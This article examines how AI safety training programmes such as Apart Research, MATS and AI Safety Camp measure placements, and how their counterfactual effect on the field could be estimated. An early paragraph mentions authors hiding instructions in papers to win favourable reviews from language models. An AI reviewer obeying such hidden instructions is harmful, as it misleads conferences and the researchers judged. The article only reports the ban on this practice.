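This does not prove that standards have fallen. ICLR's acceptance rate barely changed, from 31% to 32%, because submissions grew almost as fast as acceptances. A given paper had about the same chance as before if the additional submissions were as good as the old ones, and a better chance if many were weaker. ICLR also had 18,325 reviewers in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2024, so over half had not reviewed for it the previous year. Less experienced reviewers could make decisions less consistent, although reviewers handled only 2.6 papers each on average.

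Some overworked academics use ChatGPT to write their peer reviews, according to Transformer. ICML has condemned the practice and has also banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers to get a favourable review from a language model. Using AI to give reviewers feedback looks more promising. ICLR tried this in 2025 and found that the reviews became more specific. That makes them more useful to authors, but two sets of reviewers could still reach different decisions about the same paper.

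The conferences' totals do not show how much of the growth came from papers that AI helped to write. For Apart, it may matter more that a first-author paper is weaker evidence that a newcomer can do research alone when a language model can write much of the code and text. Employers who notice this will give such papers less weight, even if the findings are sound. Language models also make it easier to turn a weekend project into a submission, so Apart's paper count could rise without its fellows or its research getting any better.

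## Do placements show that a programme adds researchers, and how do other programmes measure it?

A job offer is better evidence of someone's ability than a workshop paper, because a mistaken hire costs the employer money. But it is still weak evidence that a training programme made a difference. The fellow might have found the job without the programme, and if not, the employer might have hired someone just as good.

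### What Apart counts as a placement

In mid-2025, Apart Research listed the employers for its placements, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Martian, a company that had taken on four people as research leads for a new interpretability team. The list also included organisations that do not mainly do AI safety research, such as AIforAnimals and the career-advice group Successif. Apart did not give most people's roles, which matters most for the large AI companies, where many jobs have nothing to do with safety.

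A separate list covered people who had moved on to other training programmes, including AI Safety Camp and MATS, a selective fellowship that pairs newcomers with established safety researchers. Apart later reported 30 placements at more than 20 organisations without defining "placement", so the total could include some of these moves.

When someone attends several programmes, each can claim credit for their career. In a dataset of 647 alumni profiles from nine fellowships, nine of the 52 Apart alumni had gone on to another fellowship. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (January 2024) cites alumni jobs including one at Apart and two as founders of Apollo Research, but an alumnus told MATS in 2024 that Apollo would not exist without MATS. Adding up the programmes' totals would therefore overstate how many people they brought into the field.

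Apart's case studies are more informative than its total because some include the person's own view of what would have happened without Apart. Luke Marks, now a research fellow at Anthropic, told Apart that the Fellowship had given him 1.5 to 2 years of "counterfactual career progress". If he would have reached the same point two years later, the field gained about two years of his work rather than a whole career. Philip Quirke went from an IT career with no AI experience to research lead at Martian and research project manager at the safety organisation FAR.AI. He calls his time at Apart a "transformation", which suggests a larger effect, but he gives no estimate. According to Apart, Sami Jawhar joined METR largely because of a hackathon project, and METR could confirm or correct this.

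Apart's 30 placements can't be divided by its 105 fellows to get a placement rate of 29%, because some placements came straight from hackathons. Quirke's two roles could also count once or twice. Recent fellows have had little time to find a job, and experienced professionals may not want a new one. Calculating a proper rate would require following one cohort of fellows for a fixed period and reporting how many had wanted a new job.

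### An audit of 17 programmes

In 2026, an evaluation specialist with no stake in any of the programmes audited what 17 of them, including Apart, had published about their results. None had published a comparison group, a follow-up of rejected applicants or a randomised trial. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only one gave a cost per outcome that included all costs. None had set its outcome measures before a cohort began.

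The audit covered only public evidence. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, replied that Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results. The largest funder may therefore know much more than the audit suggests, but small donors and other programmes can't learn much from unpublished results.

The auditor also set out two conditions that a placement must meet before it counts as growth for the field. The person would not otherwise have got there, and nobody equally good would otherwise have filled the post. In rough terms:

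additional researchers = placements × share who would not have got there anyway × share of those posts that would not have been filled as well

Nobody has measured either share for Apart. As an invented example, suppose that half of its 30 placements meet the first condition and that 30% of those also meet the second. That gives 30 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 4.5 additional researchers, and raises the $17,500 per placement calculated earlier to about $117,000 per additional researcher. Shares of 0.8 and 0.8 would give 19 researchers, and shares of 0.2 and 0.1 would give fewer than one. The unknown shares affect the estimate far more than whether Apart missed a few career moves at its local sites.

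The formula is crude because it treats each post as all or nothing. A slightly better hire adds some value, and the candidate who loses out may do useful safety work elsewhere. Founders do not take an existing vacancy, but they often need money from the same few foundations. Arb Research argues that when a safety funder supports new researchers in general, the gain is only how much better their project is than the next one it could have funded.

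Most programmes that mention a counterfactual ask participants about the first condition, and none of the 17 has published anything on the second. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours has come closest, reporting 15 headhunting cases in which the employer hired someone it was not otherwise considering. When an employer hires an alumnus, other programmes could similarly ask who else was in the final round and what the employer would have done if the alumnus had not applied.

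### What other programmes publish

The programmes' headline figures are hard to compare because they measure different things in different groups of people. In the table, a dash means no published cost per outcome.

| Programme | Date | Headline figure | Measured among | Cost per outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apart | November 2025 | 30 placements | Fellows and hackathon participants | – |
| MATS | 2024 | 78% working on AI alignment, including independent researchers and interns | 72 survey respondents, 46% of alumni | – |
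| AI Safety Camp | January 2024 | 8% plausibly changed career path | 101 participants in three online camps | $12,000–30,000 per new researcher |
| ML4Good | 2026 | Survey results, extended to people who did not reply | Alumni | Published, including overheads |
| LASR Labs | 2026 | 90% went on to work in AI safety or security | Alumni, number not given | – |
| Talos | 2026 | 70%, apparently working in the field | 58 of 83 alumni | – |
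| BlueDot | 2026 | 25% in "impactful roles" within six months | Graduates, number not given | – |

The auditor found the LASR Labs figure only in recruitment posts and the Talos figure only in a donation appeal. BlueDot, which has raised $35 million, did not define "impactful role". ML4Good, which runs short training courses, was not among the 17 programmes, but it published its assessment in response to the audit. It chose its outcome measures before surveying alumni, though not before running the courses, and it aims to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

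Non-response makes MATS's placement rate uncertain. Of its 72 respondents, 78% were working on alignment, but they made up only 46% of the roughly 157 alumni of its first four programmes. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the non-respondents were working on alignment, to 90%, if all of them were.

MATS also found that 78% of respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. This figure is hard to interpret because it combines the two answers, and "possibly" is a very weak claim. Another 10% said that MATS had sped up their publication by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. The auditor was more struck that 30% of alumni would have taken part without any stipend. People that committed might well have entered the field without the programme.

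A later survey, reported in MATS (2026), is relevant to the second condition. Of the 123 alumni who answered it in 2025, 32 said the programme had improved their skills, 30 that it had strengthened their CV, 24 that it had given them professional connections and 21 that it had got them a mentor's reference. Better skills can add to the field's research, while a stronger CV or a reference may mainly help someone get a job over another applicant.

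AI Safety Camp's figure comes from a stricter method. Arb Research found that 21 of 101 participants had no publications on AI or AI safety before the camp but at least one afterwards, not counting the camp project or follow-up work. After it excluded people with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, eight remained who had plausibly changed direction. It rounded this to 5–10% of participants. At a cost of $60,000 to $300,000 per 100 participants, that gave $6,000 to $60,000 per new researcher, with middle estimates of $12,000 and $30,000.

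This method has the advantage of not depending on who answers a survey. Arb Research also ran a survey, in which four of 24 respondents said the camp had been pivotal. If nobody else among the 249 people covered changed direction, the rate is 1.6% and the cost per new researcher rises to between $37,000 and $187,000. Arb disclosed that the assessment was not fully independent. The camp's organisers commissioned it and commented on a draft, and Arb's directors are alumni of the camp. The assessment also had no comparison group, so some of the eight might have started publishing anyway. Even so, its estimate is the most useful one in the table for a donor, because Arb tried to count people who would not otherwise have joined the field.

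### Why one ranking would mislead

Ranking these programmes by placement rate would mostly reward selectivity. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to Kidd's essay *AI safety undervalues founders* and the discussion below it. A programme that picks the strongest 4% of a large pool should place most of them even if it teaches them nothing. Apart's Sprints admit nearly everyone, including people who only want to find out whether they like the work.

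Suppose a fellowship places 80 of its 100 participants in research jobs, but 70 of them would have found such jobs anyway. An open hackathon places three of its 100 participants, one of whom would have found such a job anyway. The fellowship's placement rate is about 27 times the hackathon's, but it adds only five times as many researchers (ten compared with two). If the fellowship costs hundreds of times as much per participant, the hackathon costs far less per researcher added.

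The programmes also depend on one another. If a hackathon persuades a physicist to apply to MATS, and MATS prepares her for a job, neither could have produced the result alone. Apart's Fellowship is more comparable to MATS than its Sprints are, but many fellows keep their existing jobs, so a lower placement rate would not show that the Fellowship was less effective.

### Comparing fellows with near misses

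The auditor proposed a way to test the first condition with data that most selective programmes already have. These programmes score their applicants and admit those above a cutoff. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff should be similar on average, apart from admission, so a later difference in their careers is probably due to the programme. Researchers have used this method, called a regression discontinuity design, to study early-career grants and start-up accelerators.

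The study's main outcome would be whether an applicant works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a second measure. Both are usually visible on LinkedIn or in conference proceedings, so the study would not need a survey. It would need a legal basis for using applicants' data, because they supplied it for a selection decision. To limit the temptation to publish only good news, one commenter suggested registering the analysis in advance and having someone classify the outcomes without knowing who was admitted.

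Some evidence suggests that applicants who narrowly miss admission are comparable to those who get in. MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's selection data, found that information from applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings across three cohorts. A coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did. But mentors rate only admitted applicants, so these results may understate how well applications predict performance across the whole pool.

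The choice of cut-off also matters. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort, and around 600 advanced to the last stage on a single score. Comparing applicants just above and just below that score would reveal very little, because those just above it almost never got a place. It would be better to compare the 63 people on the waiting list with the 120 or so who received offers, particularly the offer-holders whom mentors ranked lowest. Apart could similarly compare Sprint teams that narrowly missed an invitation to the Studio with those that narrowly received one. The drift that Schipper found in his own scoring would help, because it makes decisions near the cut-off closer to random.

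Sample size is a serious problem. If half of rejected applicants found safety jobs anyway, a study of 60 admitted and 60 rejected applicants would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if admission raised that share by about 25 percentage points. A small study that found no effect would therefore not show that the programmes had failed. With 500 people in each group, a rise of about nine points would be enough. LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people at a time, so programmes would have to pool their data, and the result would be an average across them.

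Kidd objected that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into the field faster, not to place people who would never have got there. The design can account for this if researchers record when each person starts their first safety job. They could then look for a speed-up like the 1.5 to 2 years Marks estimated.

Other replies pointed out that programmes save employers work by screening applicants. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who gave more weight to direct experience of working with a candidate, or a trusted colleague's endorsement, than to publications. Screening is useful, but it complicates the near-miss study. If a fellow gets a job that would otherwise have gone to someone who narrowly missed the programme, the study records a gain for the fellow and a loss for the other person, but the field has the same number of researchers. A positive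 result would therefore show only that the first condition is met.

A harder objection, from an ML4Good staff member, is that the three best participants in a group of 15 often matter more than the other 12 combined, and are never near the admission cutoff. The auditor answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. That is plausible for ordinary jobs but less convincing for founders, who may need a particular mentor or collaborator at the right time. A near-miss study would help a funder decide whether to pay for ten more places, but it could miss most of the value of a programme whose best alumni start organisations.

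Kidd argued from urgency mainly in reply to another suggestion, that MATS should choose fellows by lottery from its best applicants for one round. He expects transformative AI within a few years and thinks every cohort counts. The mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows and might leave if MATS assigned them weaker ones, and important results take six to 18 months to appear. These are good reasons to avoid a lottery but much weaker reasons to avoid studying past applicants, which would not change anyone's place or take up mentors' time. Kidd himself has suggested a study comparing the outcomes of several training programmes over time.

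### Are junior researchers scarce?

Even a perfect near-miss study would not settle the second condition, which depends on the job market. Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, and that many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Żurek describes shortages in other roles: research managers, experienced operations staff, senior researchers who can supervise others, and grantmakers, of whom only 30 to 60 work on AI safety worldwide.

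The MATS interviews support this. Organisations told MATS that they lacked senior people to supervise juniors, so they hired only juniors who needed little supervision. They also expected AI to reduce demand for junior technical work within two to five years. If so, one more junior applicant will often replace another, and the second share in the formula is small.

Żurek, who had been in the field for only four months, relies heavily on material from MATS, so the two sources are not fully independent. Żurek is cautious about job outcomes. MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni went on to work on AI safety. Chris Clay estimated a similar share across several fellowships, but judged quickly and without a formal definition who counted as working in the field. If the figure is roughly right, most fellows have so far found work in the field, but the much larger numbers graduating now may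 not.

Kidd is more optimistic about expansion. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, he argues that many research agendas could absorb more people, and that the main constraints are shortages of training programmes and founders. Applications to become a MATS fellow were growing 1.8-fold a year, he writes, while the number of working researchers grew only 1.25-fold. He believes the gap reflects too little training, but too few jobs could also explain it. A critic replied that rapid growth lowers quality and attracts people who learn to game the selection process.

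Coefficient Giving makes the broadest case for spending on talent. Its capacity-building team, which funds work to bring more people into the field, gave away over $150 million in 2025. In its 2023 survey of 329 people doing or likely to do important work on catastrophic risks, 60% named a programme or organisation it funded among the four main influences on their careers. Such influences are clearly common among people who entered the field, but the survey left out those who attended the same events and went into other work, and it could not show who would have entered the field anyway. University groups were the most common influence, named by 25%, while only 2% named MATS, which was then quite new.

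Capacity building also includes finding managers and founders, so it can be worthwhile even if there are already enough junior researchers. Apart is better placed to find them than its "fellow" label suggests, since it says about 30–40% of its Sprint participants are mid-career technical people. Experience in another field does not immediately qualify someone to supervise safety research, but Żurek notes that a good research manager need not be an outstanding researcher. Quirke's job managing research at FAR.AI is one that organisations struggle to fill. Two other Apart alumni, Cameron Tice and Zainab Ali Majid, founded organisations that could create jobs for others. Each of these three people counts as a single placement but could easily be worth more to the field than several junior hires.
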